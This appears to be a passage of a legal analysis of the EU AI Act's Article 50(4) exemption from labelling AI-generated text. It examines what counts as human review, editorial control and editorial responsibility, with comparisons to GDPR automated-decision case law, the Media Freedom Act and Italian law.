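| AI changes after sign-off | No rule | Substantive changes void the exemption | Someone must review the version that readers will see |
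| The reviewer | Relevant "competence" | Relevant "knowledge" | Less emphasis on formal qualifications |

The fact-checking minimum is probably the most important change. Under the draft, a lawyer who read an AI-written article only for defamation had arguably examined its substance with relevant competence. The July text also requires her or someone else to check that the article is accurate. This brings human review closer to editorial control, which already included fact-checking in May.

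By excluding automated review, the July text prevents publishers from arguing that a better automated check would be enough. The European Commission's May draft had left room for that argument because it addressed the point only through an example. It rejected the case of articles that a second AI system reviews and edits before a human editor does a superficial grammar check.

The July rule on later AI changes closes another gap in the draft, which required a person to examine the text but did not address changes made between that examination and publication. A publisher could have claimed the exemption for an article that an AI system had rewritten after a person approved it. Because the order of these steps now matters, a publisher may have to move its human check to the end of the process.

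The Commission does not explain why it replaced "competence" with "knowledge". In *Deepfakes, Chatbots, AI-Generated Text*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig had read the draft as requiring a reviewer with "relevant expertise". "Competence" can suggest a formal qualification, and in EU law it often means legal authority to act. "Knowledge" more clearly includes a local reporter who has covered the council for years but has no training in administrative law. The change is modest, because the reviewer still needs professional judgement. The July text also keeps the old idea in one of its new examples, where the Commission says that a self-published, AI-generated book on climate change that no "competent natural or legal person" has reviewed does not qualify.

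The Commission also changed the role of professional standards. In May it said that deployers "may also rely" on them where relevant and appropriate, which could have meant that following a professional code was an alternative to the test. In July it wrote that deployers may rely on such standards to show that they meet the requirements, so a code of ethics can help to prove that a review took place but does not replace the review.

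The final definitions give more flexibility to media service providers, meaning press, broadcasting and similar organisations under the European Media Freedom Act (EMFA). The definitions are "without prejudice" to these organisations' existing review procedures and professional standards, and the Commission added that they may rely on these to benefit from the exemption. The Swedish Union of Journalists and Norwegian Union of Journalists had wanted more. In *Safeguarding Editorial Independence in the AI Act* (2026), they objected to the records that the first draft of the Code would have required for each text, and argued that certain media outlets with legal responsibility for what they publish should be presumed to exercise editorial control.

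Neither the Guidelines nor the final Code contains that presumption. Bontcheva and colleagues let media service providers use the exemption "by applying" their existing procedures, so a newspaper has to follow its procedures, not just have them. If it normally posts AI summaries that no one has read, the Commission has no review to defer to. It is less clear whether an established procedure that involves real editing but no separate fact-check would qualify. The words "without prejudice" suggest that the Commission would accept it, which would make the fact-checking minimum stricter for a public agency than for a newspaper.

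### Whether someone must read every item

Some publishers use AI systems to continuously produce short texts from data. Suppose a regional news site publishes 300 AI-written reports on planning decisions each day. An editor chose the data source, wrote the instructions and tested the system on past decisions. Each day she reads 15 of the reports and the other 285 are published unread, though she can stop publication at any time.

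One can reasonably argue that she controls all 300. Article 50(4) requires a "process", and the European Commission defines editorial control by authority over the content, without mentioning reading. No editor-in-chief reads every line of a daily newspaper. The Commission also wants editorial responsibility in the AI Act to follow media law. The EMFA defines it as effective control over the selection and organisation of programmes or press publications, which fits someone who runs a stream.

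The argument against is stronger. The exemption applies to content that has undergone human review or editorial control, and the Commission applies the labelling duty to each output of an AI system. It also does not accept editorial policies, automated review or approval without substantive engagement as sufficient. The editor's instructions to the system resemble a policy, and software that releases reports without a human decision offers at most automated review. An editor-in-chief who has not read an article relies on colleagues who have, but no one has read the 285 reports. The EMFA definition does not make up for the missing review because it concerns editorial responsibility, a separate condition.

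The Code does not require signatories to document each review, but this does not seem to help the editor. Bontcheva and colleagues exempt signatories only from recording "individual instances" of review or control, and that wording assumes that such instances take place.

At least one press-council standard, Press Councils EU's *Guideline for article 12 on journalism and artificial intelligence* (2024), also expects editors to tell readers when automated processes produced an item, even though the editors control the system. It makes editors responsible for automated news production, partly because they guide the developers who build the systems. However, the guideline is weaker evidence than it looks, because it also expects disclosure for partly automated items and has no exemption for those an editor has reviewed.

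Publishers have another reason to want a broad reading of the exemption. Under Article 18 of the EMFA, very large online platforms must give a media service provider reasons and usually 24 hours to reply before they suspend or restrict its content for breaking their terms. To get this protection, the provider must declare that it does not publish AI-generated content without "human review or editorial control", the same words as in the AI Act. A publisher that labels unreviewed AI-generated text complies with Article 50(4) of the AI Act but still cannot truthfully make that declaration.

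EMMA and ENPA, the European associations of magazine and newspaper publishers, raised this problem when the Commission consulted on Article 18. They argued that a publication should not lose its protection for carrying AI-generated weather updates, live sports results and stock market tickers if it publishes everything under editorial responsibility. They said that "pure AI media" without human oversight should have no protection. Their argument concerns the status of a whole publication, and they did not claim that anyone reviews each weather update. The argument therefore gives little support to exempting unread text under the AI Act.

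In its *Commission guidelines on the implementation of the declaration functionality* (February 2026), the European Commission suggested only that media organisations could describe which staff review AI-generated content. It did not settle what the shared phrase "human review or editorial control" means, and it left Article 50 of the AI Act to separate guidance.

The better reading is that a person must examine each text, though it need not be the same person each time or the editor-in-chief. The news site should therefore label the 285 unread reports. Reading a sample can show that the system usually works, but it is not a review of the reports outside the sample.

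This result may not apply to two kinds of report stream. Software that only inserts numbers into sentences following human-written rules is probably not an AI system under the Act, so Article 50 would not apply to it. And if an AI system uses the same fixed sentences in every report, a reviewer could approve the sentences once and then check every new figure against the source, which arguably covers the substance of each report. This approach doesn't work if the system writes new sentences for each report, because any of them could contain an error.

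### When approval amounts to review

In one European Commission example, AI-generated public safety warnings qualify for the exemption if a public official approves them before distribution and the civil protection agency takes responsibility for them. The Commission also rejects cursory approval, but it does not say what the official in this example does before approving a warning. The example also appeared in the May draft, before fact-checking became a minimum requirement for human review.

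The example and the rule are consistent only if "approved" means that the official has examined the warning. Suppose an AI system drafts a warning that a river will reach seven metres by 6 p.m. and that two districts must evacuate by 4 p.m. An official compares the height, times and districts with the flood forecast and evacuation plan, then approves the warning. This may take two minutes, but she has checked every fact. A colleague who selects thirty such warnings and approves them all with one click has not checked their content, even if the agency's system records both officials' actions as "approved".

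The official's position also matters. A duty officer in civil protection will usually know enough to review a flood warning, and may also exercise editorial control if she can change or stop it. A receptionist who must press the button before the system sends the message lacks the knowledge to review it and the power to change or stop it.

If an emergency leaves no time for even a short check, the agency can send the warning immediately with a label. The law enforcement exception does not cover floods.

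### One council summary in five workflows

The Commission's example of an AI-generated newspaper summary about a town council's decision can show how these standards work together. Suppose the reporter's article says that the council will close the swimming pool in 2028 unless the regional government pays for repairs. The AI-generated summary leaves out the condition and reads, "The council has voted to close the swimming pool in 2028." The newspaper's publisher holds editorial responsibility in every case, so whether the exemption applies depends on the review.

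| Workflow | Does the summary need a label? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Software posts the summary automatically | Yes | No person has examined it |
| A copy editor corrects its grammar | Yes | The check is purely formal |
| A second AI system reviews it | Yes | Automated review does not qualify |
| A reporter checks its facts | No | A person with relevant knowledge has examined the substance |
| A reporter checks its facts, then an AI system rewrites it | Yes, unless someone reviews the new version | A substantive AI change after review voids the exemption |

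If the summary is posted automatically, a person may have written and checked the original article, but that review does not cover the summary, which is a separate text. Checking the article could not reveal that the summary left out a condition. A grammar check of the summary would also miss the omission, because the sentence is grammatically correct.

The second AI system might well detect the omission and restore the condition. The summary would then be accurate but would still need a label, because no person has considered it. A quick human grammar check would not remove that need, because the European Commission specifically rejects combining an AI check with a human grammar check.

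When the reporter compares the summary with her article, she can add the missing condition and publish the summary without a label. The summary also needs no label if the editor-in-chief exercises control over it, a case the Commission added to its examples in July. If the reporter checks carefully but overlooks the omission, the summary has still undergone review, because the exemption depends on the review process rather than the accuracy of the text. However, an authority could take an obvious error as a sign that the check was cursory.

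In the last workflow, the reporter restores the condition and approves the summary. An AI system then shortens it to "Swimming pool to close in 2028" to fit a phone alert. This removes the condition again, after the reporter has finished her review. The newspaper must label the alert or have someone check it before it goes out. If the AI system had only removed a double space, the reporter's review would still count.

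## Who holds editorial responsibility

The newspaper's publisher held editorial responsibility for every version of the council summary, so the exemption depended only on the review. Article 50(4) also requires "a natural or legal person" to hold editorial responsibility for the publication, so other publishers can fail to qualify even after a careful review. The Act does not define editorial responsibility.

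### Ultimate legal responsibility

In the Guidelines, the European Commission defines the holder of editorial responsibility as the person with ultimate legal responsibility for the publication, including its human review or editorial control. Its examples are an individual, an editorial board and the publishing company. The word "ultimate" suggests that when a sub-editor approves an article, the responsibility lies with her employer, who is accountable to people outside the organisation. An AI system cannot hold this responsibility because it is neither a natural nor a legal person, so a website that credits its articles to an AI "reporter" still needs a person or company to hold it.

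Most editorial boards are committees without legal personality, so the board itself usually could not hold editorial responsibility, though its members or the company that appointed them could. Some public bodies have the same problem. The Act's definition of a deployer includes public authorities, agencies and "other bodies", but the exemption mentions only natural and legal persons. If a city's health department has no legal personality, the city would have to hold editorial responsibility for the department's website.

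The Commission also expects the responsible person's identity and contact details to be public and easy to find. A publisher can give a role, such as "editor-in-chief", instead of an employee's name. The details can go in a website's terms and conditions or, in print, in the colophon, the panel that lists who produced a publication. An AI label in the terms and conditions would not count. The rule is probably looser for contact details because readers need them only when they have a question or complaint.

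In the Code, Bontcheva and colleagues include a similar commitment to publish contact details. Media service providers may follow their existing procedures instead of making the wider commitment on review and responsibility, provided they are already subject to editorial standards and to regulation or self-regulation. A news site outside any such framework would have to make the same commitment as a company or public agency. The summary in IRIS Legal Observations' *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* incorrectly attributes the wider commitment to all signatories.

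Public contact details matter because the definition alone excludes few publishers. Someone is usually liable for a publication under national law, so almost any identifiable publisher could claim to hold ultimate legal responsibility. A website whose owner nobody can trace is the clearest example of one that fails to meet the definition. But Article 50(4) does not require contact details, so a court could find that a well-known company held editorial responsibility even if it published none.

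A publisher would weaken its claim to the exemption by posting a notice that it "accepts no responsibility" for its AI-written articles. The Commission opens the exemption to deployers that assume editorial responsibility, and this publisher has publicly declined to do so, though it might still be legally liable for the articles.

### How media law defines the term

The EU's *European Media Freedom Act* (EMFA, 2024) defines editorial responsibility in Article 2(8) as effective control over both the selection of programmes or press publications and their organisation, for the purpose of providing a media service, "regardless of the existence of liability under national law". Editorial responsibility under the EMFA therefore depends on who decides what appears, whereas under the Commission's reading of the AI Act it depends on who is legally responsible for it.

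Editorial responsibility can fall on different companies under the EMFA and the Guidelines. If a subsidiary chooses and arranges the articles on a news site, but its parent company has ultimate legal responsibility for publishing them, the subsidiary would hold editorial responsibility under the EMFA and the parent would hold it under the Guidelines. At most newspapers, one company does both, which is why the European Commission says the two concepts may overlap, particularly when the deployer is also a media service provider.

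The Commission distinguishes editorial responsibility under the AI Act from editorial responsibility under the European Media Freedom Act (EMFA) because the exemption is also open to deployers outside the media. The EMFA definition applies only to media services, whose principal purpose, or that of a separable section, is to provide programmes or press publications to the general public. The EMFA's preamble excludes corporate communication and the distribution of informational material for public or private entities. If the AI Act used the same definition, a listed company could not hold editorial responsibility for its own sustainability report, nor could a civil protection agency for a flood warning. Neither could use the exemption, although Article 50(4) does not reserve it for the media.

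This explains why the AI Act needs a broader concept, but not why legal responsibility should be the test. The Commission wants editorial responsibility interpreted in line with media law, yet the EMFA definition does not depend on liability. The Commission's definition also brings back something close to what negotiators removed in December 2023, when they deleted liability as an alternative to editorial responsibility. They apparently thought that the two were different and that liability alone should not be enough.

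A court could therefore require the responsible person to have effective control over what is published, either in addition to legal responsibility or instead of it. A publisher that decides what to publish and is legally responsible for it would meet either requirement.

### Applying the condition to different publishers

The holder of editorial responsibility depends on who publishes the text, not on who wrote the prompt:

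| Case | Who normally holds editorial responsibility |
|---|---|
| Newspaper | The publishing company |
| Research centre's blog | The centre, or the university it belongs to |
| Listed company's report | The company |
| Public agency's warning | The agency, or the state or city it belongs to |
| Freelancer's article | The freelancer on her own website; otherwise the publication that runs it |
| Text from a commissioned agency | The client, if it publishes the text in its own name |
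| Self-published book | The author |
| Post on a hosting platform | The person or organisation that posts it |

The Guidelines include examples involving a newspaper, a research centre, a company and a public agency. In the newspaper example, the editor-in-chief controls the text and the publishing company holds editorial responsibility, so the same person or organisation need not do both. In the company example, the Commission mentions the staff who review the report but doesn't say who holds editorial responsibility for it. Presumably the company does, since it publishes the report on its own website.

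Freelancers are harder to classify because the person who uses the AI system may not be the publisher. If a newspaper has a freelancer use an AI system on its behalf and under its control, the newspaper is the deployer. If the freelancer drafts an article with a chatbot on her own initiative and then sells it to the newspaper, she is probably the deployer, while the newspaper holds editorial responsibility. The exemption can still apply, because Article 50(4) requires a person to hold editorial responsibility but does not require that person to be the deployer.

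If the newspaper prints the freelancer's article without reviewing it, she must ensure that it is labelled, even though she does not control the page. She should therefore tell the newspaper that she used AI. The Commission expects deployers in complex production and distribution chains to take proportionate steps to get labels displayed, for example through their contracts with distributors.

The same split can arise when a ministry commissions a brochure on pension reform and lets the agency decide whether and how to use AI. The agency is the deployer, but the ministry publishes the brochure and holds editorial responsibility. If the agency's staff review the text, the ministry is also responsible for their review. If nobody reviews the text and it has no label, the agency has breached the labelling duty, which falls on the deployer. The contract should settle who reviews the brochure and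 who adds any label.

A self-published author who writes professionally is both the deployer and the person with editorial responsibility. In the Commission's example of an AI-generated book on climate change, the book fails to qualify for the exemption because nobody competent has reviewed it, not because nobody is responsible. The Commission also expects readers to be able to find out who is responsible, which is a problem for an author who uses a pen name. She could publish through a company named in the edition notice, or label the book.

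A platform that only hosts a book is not a deployer. According to the preamble to the European Media Freedom Act, such platforms help organise content, including through algorithms, but generally do not exercise editorial responsibility over it. An anonymous user therefore cannot claim the exemption by saying that the platform holds editorial responsibility. A platform that edits a section of its own may also be a media service provider. If it uses AI to write news summaries for that section, it needs to label them or meet both conditions of the exemption itself.

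### Declarations to large platforms

Media service providers also have to address editorial responsibility and AI if they want Article 18 of the EMFA to protect them when a very large online platform plans to restrict their content.

To obtain it, they make several declarations to the platform. Under Article 18(1)(d), they declare either that they exercise editorial responsibility under regulation and the oversight of a national regulator, or that they follow a widely recognised co-regulatory or self-regulatory scheme, such as a press council. Under Article 18(1)(e), they declare that all AI-generated content they offer undergoes "human review or editorial control".

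The regulation requires less than Taylor Wessing suggests when it describes the protection as dependent on a provider declaring "whether and how" it uses AI. A publisher could draft every article with AI and make the declaration without describing its methods, as long as people review the articles or exercise editorial control over them. Providers may also state which roles review AI-generated content or take editorial responsibility for it, but the European Commission does not want platforms to reject a declaration that omits this information.

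The declaration in point (e) differs from the AI Act's exemption in three ways:

- It covers all AI-generated content, including pictures and fiction, while the exemption covers only public-interest text.
- It does not mention editorial responsibility, which is already part of the definition of a media service provider.
- It concerns everything the provider publishes, while the exemption applies to each text separately.

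Taking full responsibility for an AI-generated weather update that no one had reviewed would therefore not make the declaration true. EMMA and ENPA, however, wanted editorial responsibility alone to be enough for the exemption.

A platform may invalidate a declaration it has accepted if the provider no longer meets one of the declared requirements. Regulators, press councils and fact-checking organisations can alert the platform to a problem. The publisher may then lose its protection under Article 18, but that loss does not determine whether it has complied with the AI Act.

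An accepted declaration does not prove that a particular article was reviewed, or make the responsible person easy to find. The platform must publish most of the declaration but not the provider's legal name and contact details, so the publisher still has to make these available elsewhere.

### Text that meets only one condition

A text needs a label unless it has been reviewed and someone holds editorial responsibility for it.

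If a listed company accepts responsibility for an AI-generated sustainability report that none of its staff has read, investors know whom to blame for a false emissions figure, but nobody had a chance to catch it before publication. If a retired civil servant carefully checks every AI-written article on an EU policy website whose owner is untraceable, she may catch most errors, but someone wrongly accused of fraud in an article has no publisher to contact. Nobody is accountable if she stops checking, either.

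Editorial responsibility gives a company a reason to make sure the human review takes place, and the review lets the company correct errors before it has to answer for them.

*Who has to say it was AI?*, from the Media and Journalism Research Center (MJRC), also treats both conditions as necessary. MJRC is studying how European news organisations apply the rule and will compare what audiences can see with what newsrooms describe, according to its *AI Transparency Project Description* (2026). The study could therefore show whether readers can find out who is responsible for an AI-generated article.

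The Code's faulty "and", mentioned earlier, affects exactly these cases. Bontcheva and colleagues define the "published text" that signatories must label as text that meets *neither* condition, whereas the Act requires a label unless a text meets *both*:

| Human review or editorial control? | Editorial responsibility? | Label under the Act? | Label under the Code's definition, read literally? |
|---|---|---|---|
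| Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Yes | No | Yes | No |
| No | Yes | Yes | No |
| No | No | Yes | Yes |

The Code's definition of "published text" almost certainly contains a drafting mistake. The Code reproduces Article 50(4) in full, and it requires signatories who cannot rely on existing media procedures to have policies that provide for both review and responsibility. The definition also makes those policies impossible to follow literally, because they must ensure that "published text" undergoes review or control before publication, but the definition covers only text that has undergone neither.

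Signatories cannot safely rely on the mistake. The European Commission's *Signing the Code of Practice on transparency of AI-generated content* says that any enforcement would be for breaches of Article 50, not for failing to follow the Code. If the listed company signed the Code and left its unread report unlabelled, it would still breach the Act, even though it could point to the Code's definition. To publish without a label, the company needs someone to review the report, and the policy website needs an identifiable owner who takes responsibility for its articles.

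## What it means for a human to play the decisive role

A listed company does not have to label its sustainability report if a compliance officer has checked it and the company takes responsibility for publishing it, even if an AI system wrote every sentence. That may surprise anyone who expects the exemption to depend on whether a person or the AI system played the "decisive role". Article 50(4) does not use that phrase, which can mean any of three things:

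- authorship, or who wrote most of the words
- power, or who could have changed or rejected them
- judgement, or who in fact settled what the text says

Suppose a regional newspaper gives an AI system a rail operator's plan to close a branch line in 2029, and the system drafts a 500-word article. The editor checks every date, name, figure and quotation against the plan. She also phones the operator about a passenger number that looks too low but turns out to be right. She finds no mistakes and publishes the draft unchanged. The newspaper's publisher holds editorial responsibility.

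Judgement was divided between the AI system and the editor. The system wrote the article and selected what to include, what to put first and how to phrase it. The editor had the power to change or reject the article, and decided that its claims were true and that it was fit to publish.

The editor's judgement mattered even though she changed nothing, because her decision to publish depended on what the draft said. A colleague who approves drafts unread would have published the same article, but would also have published it if it had wrongly given the closing date as 2027. The editor would have corrected that error.

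### What the exemption requires of each

Who wrote the words of a text matters for the labelling duty but not for the exemption. If a reporter asks a chatbot why rents are rising and puts its answer into her own words without checking it, the main point of her article comes from the chatbot, but the article needs no label because she wrote the words. If an economist gives a chatbot notes of her finished argument and has it write her column, the judgement is hers, but the column needs a label unless it qualifies for the exemption.

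Once a text comes under the labelling rule, how much of it the AI system wrote does not affect whether it can be exempt. The European Commission's examples of exempt text include AI-generated texts.

The power to stop publication matters more, because editorial control depends on it. A person can review a text without that power, but whoever holds editorial responsibility normally has it.

The exemption requires someone to engage with the substance of the text and check its facts, but it does not require a person to have chosen the topic, angle or structure. The rail article, for example, could give the operator's reasons five paragraphs and the passengers' objections one sentence. Even if every statement were correct, the AI system would have determined the emphasis. An editor who examines the substance properly should notice the imbalance, but fact-checking is the only element of human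 review that the Commission expressly calls a minimum.

### Meaningful involvement under the GDPR

Regulators and courts have faced a similar problem under Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The standard example is the automatic refusal of an online credit application. The right has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. A newspaper article is rarely a decision of this kind, so the GDPR tests apply to publishers only by analogy.

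A bank could try to avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by having an employee click "confirm" after each automated refusal. The *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017, revised 2018), from the EU data protection authorities' Article 29 Working Party, require meaningful oversight by someone with the authority and competence to change the decision, who should consider all the relevant data. An employee who routinely applies automated results without any actual influence on them does not count. But if an automated process in effect makes a recommendation, and a person takes other factors into account before deciding, the decision is not solely automated.

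Spain's data protection authority (AEPD) repeats this standard in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions* and adds that human participation must be active. The Dutch authority published more detailed guidance in July 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, the people assessing a case must consider all relevant factors, including those outside the algorithm's inputs.

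The editor of the rail article had the authority and competence to change it, and she consulted a source outside the draft. Only her "actual influence" is in doubt, because the text would have been the same without her. But if influence required a change, an official could never meaningfully agree with a correct recommendation. The authorities emphasize the power to change a decision, which suggests that a person can have influence without using that power.

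The Dutch standard demands more of the editor when a draft omits something relevant. If the AI system worked only from the operator's plan, the draft will reflect the operator's view of the closure. Checking each sentence against the same plan would not reveal that a passenger group disputes the figures. To consider all relevant factors, the editor would have to look for what the plan leaves out.

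### When the machine's output is itself the decision

The leading judgment on Article 22 is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), in which the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on credit scores from the German agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused OQ a loan after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. SCHUFA gave OQ her score and outlined its method, but kept the weighting of the factors secret. It argued that its business partners made the actual decisions.

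The Court had to establish that there was a decision, that it was based solely on automated processing, and that it had legal or similarly significant effects. It read "decision" broadly enough to include the calculation of a score. The second condition was met because SCHUFA produced the score automatically. For the third, the Court relied on the German court's finding that banks "draw strongly" on the score and refuse a loan in almost all cases if it is too low. The Court concluded that calculating a score is itself an automated decision where the score plays "a determining role" in this way. This result rests on the factual finding about the banks' behaviour, according to a commentary on the academic law blog Verfassungsblog (2023).

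The Court treated SCHUFA's scoring as a decision in its own right. Otherwise, SCHUFA could have escaped Article 22 by calling its score preparatory, and the bank could not have explained a score whose workings it did not know. The Court did not classify the bank's refusal as automated or examine how carefully bank employees considered each application. The Dutch government summarised the judgment more broadly in a letter to the Eerste Kamer (2025), the upper house of parliament. According to the letter, decision-making is automated if the outcome mainly depends on the score, even when a person takes the final decision.

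By analogy, the newspaper arguably drew as strongly as possible on the AI system's draft, because it published the draft word for word. If its editors did this with almost every article, the drafts would play a determining role in what the newspaper publishes.

The analogy is weak in two respects. A bank employee who sees only a number cannot check how SCHUFA reached it, while an editor can read the whole article and compare it with the evidence. A high rate of agreement is also weaker evidence of deference when a person can check the output. If 97 of every 100 drafts are accurate, a careful editor will leave about 97 unchanged and a careless one will leave all 100. Both follow the system "in almost all cases", so a high rate of agreement does not show whether an editor has exercised judgement.

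### Symbolic review at Uber

In three linked rulings of 4 April 2023 on the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined the quality of human involvement. Metikoš (2023) explains in *Leg het me nog één keer uit* that a group of London drivers had asked how the companies' algorithms matched them with passengers, calculated fares and scored them for fraud. The court held that the GDPR right they relied on covers only solely automated decisions, so they could get an explanation only if no person had been meaningfully involved.

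One of the cases concerned drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated for alleged fraud. Uber said that when its software flagged possible fraud, a risk team in Kraków investigated each instance manually. The court of first instance had accepted this in 2021. According to the blog EU Law Analysis (2021), it did so because the drivers had not disputed Uber's statement, and Dutch civil procedure treats an undisputed statement as proven.

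The appeal court disagreed, finding that the reviews were not "much more than a purely symbolic act" (translation by the barrister Turner, 2023). WageIndicator's *April 2023* case summary reports that Uber had no personal contact with the drivers before deactivating them. The court also had no examples or figures for cases in which the risk team spoke to a driver before making a final decision.

In the Ola case, the drivers asked about fraud scores, earnings profiles and ride allocation, according to WageIndicator. Across the three rulings, the court classified the deactivations, ride allocation, pricing, driver ratings and fraud scores as automated decisions. Uber did not fully comply and incurred a €584,000 penalty in October 2023, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

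In August 2026, the Dutch Data Protection Authority imposed a far larger sanction, fining Uber €824,990,000 for automatically suspending drivers over suspected fraud or low ratings, and for permanently deactivating some with low ratings. CNIL, the French authority that had received the original complaint, attributes the fine in *Automated decisions* (2026) to a "complete absence of human intervention". Uber says its policies include human review, and it plans to appeal (Sterling, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*).

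The 2023 ruling is closer to the problem under Article 50(4), because Uber had a review team but lost for lack of evidence that the team's work mattered. A newspaper whose only evidence is that it has an editing desk would be in a similar position. The editor of the rail article can cite a phone call and a list of checked facts, so her review was more than symbolic even though it changed nothing.

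Like the exemption, the Amsterdam test is all or nothing. Once human involvement is real, the algorithm's share of the decision no longer matters. Metikoš criticises this result because an algorithm can play a crucial supporting role even when a person takes the final decision. He would extend the right to an explanation to such cases, as Austria's data protection authority did in 2020.

### Influence and oversight elsewhere in the AI Act

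The AI Act does contain a test of how much an AI system influences a result, but it applies to high-risk systems and not to labels. Under Article 6(3), a system on the Act's list of high-risk uses escapes that classification if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The Act's preamble explains that such a system has no impact on the substance of the decision. The system must also fall into one of four groups:

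- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
- It detects patterns in past decisions and is not meant to replace or influence the human assessment "without proper human review".
- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment.

A system that profiles people is always high-risk.

If Article 50(4) used the test in Article 6(3), the rail article would need a label however carefully the editor had checked it, because an AI system that drafts a whole article supplies its substance. In other cases, the Article 6(3) test would be more lenient than the current rule. The preamble's examples of minor influence include systems that adjust the tone of a finished document or translate documents for a later assessment. Under Article 50(4), a publisher that uses AI to rewrite or translate a public-interest text probably needs a label or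 the exemption.

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' capacities and limitations, interpret their output correctly and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. Overseers must also be able to disregard or reverse the output and stop the system. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) reproduces Article 14 in full.

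Most of these requirements ensure that a person *can* intervene, but the article does not specify how often she must. The rail editor would meet such a standard if she understood the drafting system's weaknesses, since she was free to reject its work. A colleague with the same training and authority might also meet it even if he approved the text unread, although the exemption would not cover that text. Article 50(4) is stricter on this point than the provision on high-risk systems because it requires someone to have examined the text.

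Langer and colleagues warn that "effective" oversight is hard to test because nobody has settled what it means. Without concrete standards, they argue, almost any arrangement could pass as compliant. The Act is more specific about remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a watchlist. With some exceptions for policing and border control, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified it.

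Regulators borrow ideas from one of these laws to interpret another. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a draft of its July guidance, draws on Article 14 of the AI Act to help interpret Article 22 of the GDPR. But both of those articles concern people whom an automated system may harm, while Article 50(4) concerns what readers know about a text.

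### Italy's requirement that intellectual work prevail

Italian law comes closest to an explicit decisive-role test. Article 13 of Italy's AI law, published in the Gazzetta Ufficiale as *Legge 23 settembre 2025, n. 132* (2025), covers the "intellectual professions", such as law and accountancy. According to the text in Finanza e Fisco, professionals may use AI only for instrumental and support activities. The intellectual work that the client is paying for must also prevail, according to Ordine Avvocati Sondrio's *In G.U. la nuova legge italiana sull'intelligenza artificiale*. The provision does not call this work "human", but the contrast with AI leaves little doubt that it means the professional's own work.

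Article 13 does not specify how to measure whether intellectual work prevails. If a tax adviser has an AI system draft a ten-page opinion in one minute and then spends four hours checking it, the AI system contributed more by word count, but the adviser contributed more by hours worked. If importance is the measure, the answer depends on the service. Checking is the core of the job if the client asked for a second opinion on a finished text, but if the client asked for original advice, the AI system may have done work that the adviser should have done.

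The rail editor has no client in this sense, so the Italian test applies to her only by analogy. She would probably fail it, because drafting an entire article is hard to describe as a support activity. She might pass if her job is to verify articles rather than write them.

The Italian test also differs from the exemption in its consequences. An Italian professional must tell the client about the AI systems used even when intellectual work prevails, whereas under Article 50(4) a sufficient human contribution removes the duty to tell readers.

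### The rail article under each test

The table applies each test to the editor who checked every fact and changed nothing. Except for the first row, the answers are analogies.

| Test | What matters | Was the editor's role sufficient? |
|---|---|---|
| Exemption in Article 50(4) | A person examined the substance, and someone holds editorial responsibility | Yes |
| GDPR guidance | A competent person with authority to change the result considered all relevant data | Yes, if she also looked for what the draft left out |
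| SCHUFA judgment | The AI output did not play a determining role | Probably not, if the newspaper adopts almost every draft |
| Amsterdam rulings | Human involvement was more than symbolic | Yes, if the newspaper can show what she checked |
| Article 6(3) of the AI Act | The AI system did not materially influence the outcome | No |
| Article 14 of the AI Act | A person could understand, override and stop the system | Yes, if she understood its weaknesses |
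| Italian Law 132/2025 | AI only supported the work, and the professional's intellectual work prevailed | Probably not |

The editor tends to pass tests that look at what a person did or could have done, but not tests that look at the weight of the AI system's contribution. Anyone who reads a decisive-role requirement into Article 50(4) must show that the provision belongs with SCHUFA, Article 6(3) and the Italian law, which use the second kind of test.

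### The case for a decisive-role requirement

The best argument starts from the purpose of the labelling rule. In SCHUFA, the CJEU repeated that judges must consider a provision's context and objectives as well as its wording. The European Commission wants Article 50 to reduce deception and manipulation at scale, but also to help people make informed decisions and to uphold personal autonomy. A fact-check only partly serves these aims.

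Forty regional newspapers might use the same AI system to cover rail closures, and the system might consistently put the operator's case first. An editor at each newspaper could check the facts, find them correct and publish the article without a label. Readers across the country would then get the same slant from what look like forty independent newsrooms. They would have no way of knowing that one system produced it, although the rule is meant to reveal this kind of influence at scale.

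SCHUFA supports this argument because the Court refused to let a company avoid Article 22 by arguing that someone else made the final decision. EU courts also tend to interpret exceptions narrowly, as the Commission does with the lighter labelling regime for artistic deepfakes. The Commission has already read conditions into "human review" that the Act does not state, such as fact-checking. Requiring the reviewer's judgement to have shaped the text would extend that approach.

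### The case against

The wording of Article 50(4) makes that step hard to justify. The exemption applies where "AI-generated content has undergone a process of human review or editorial control". This describes something people do to a text after an AI system has produced it, and it sets no limit on the system's contribution. A rule that excluded text whose content the AI system had largely determined would exclude much of the "AI-generated content" that the exemption expressly covers.

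The legislators could also have written a stricter test. Elsewhere in the Act, they referred to systems "materially influencing" an outcome and required two people to verify a biometric match, but they put nothing similar in Article 50(4). The Code's drafters tried to distinguish fully AI-generated text from AI-assisted text, then removed the categories.

A decisive-role requirement would also produce strange results. If the rail draft had contained three errors and the editor had corrected them, her influence would be obvious and the article could appear without a label. Because the draft was accurate, the newspaper would have to label the article even though she checked it just as carefully. Editors could avoid the label by rewriting a few sentences that needed no change. Publishers, who risk fines for a missing label, would have to judge whether a person or an AI system had contributed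 more to each article, with no agreed way to measure this.

SCHUFA is of limited help here because the Court was addressing a different problem, in which the agency refused to explain the score and the bank was unable to. Under Article 50(4), a publisher can use the exemption only if someone has examined the whole text and someone holds legal responsibility for it. These requirements fit the concern about accountability behind the 2022 amendment.

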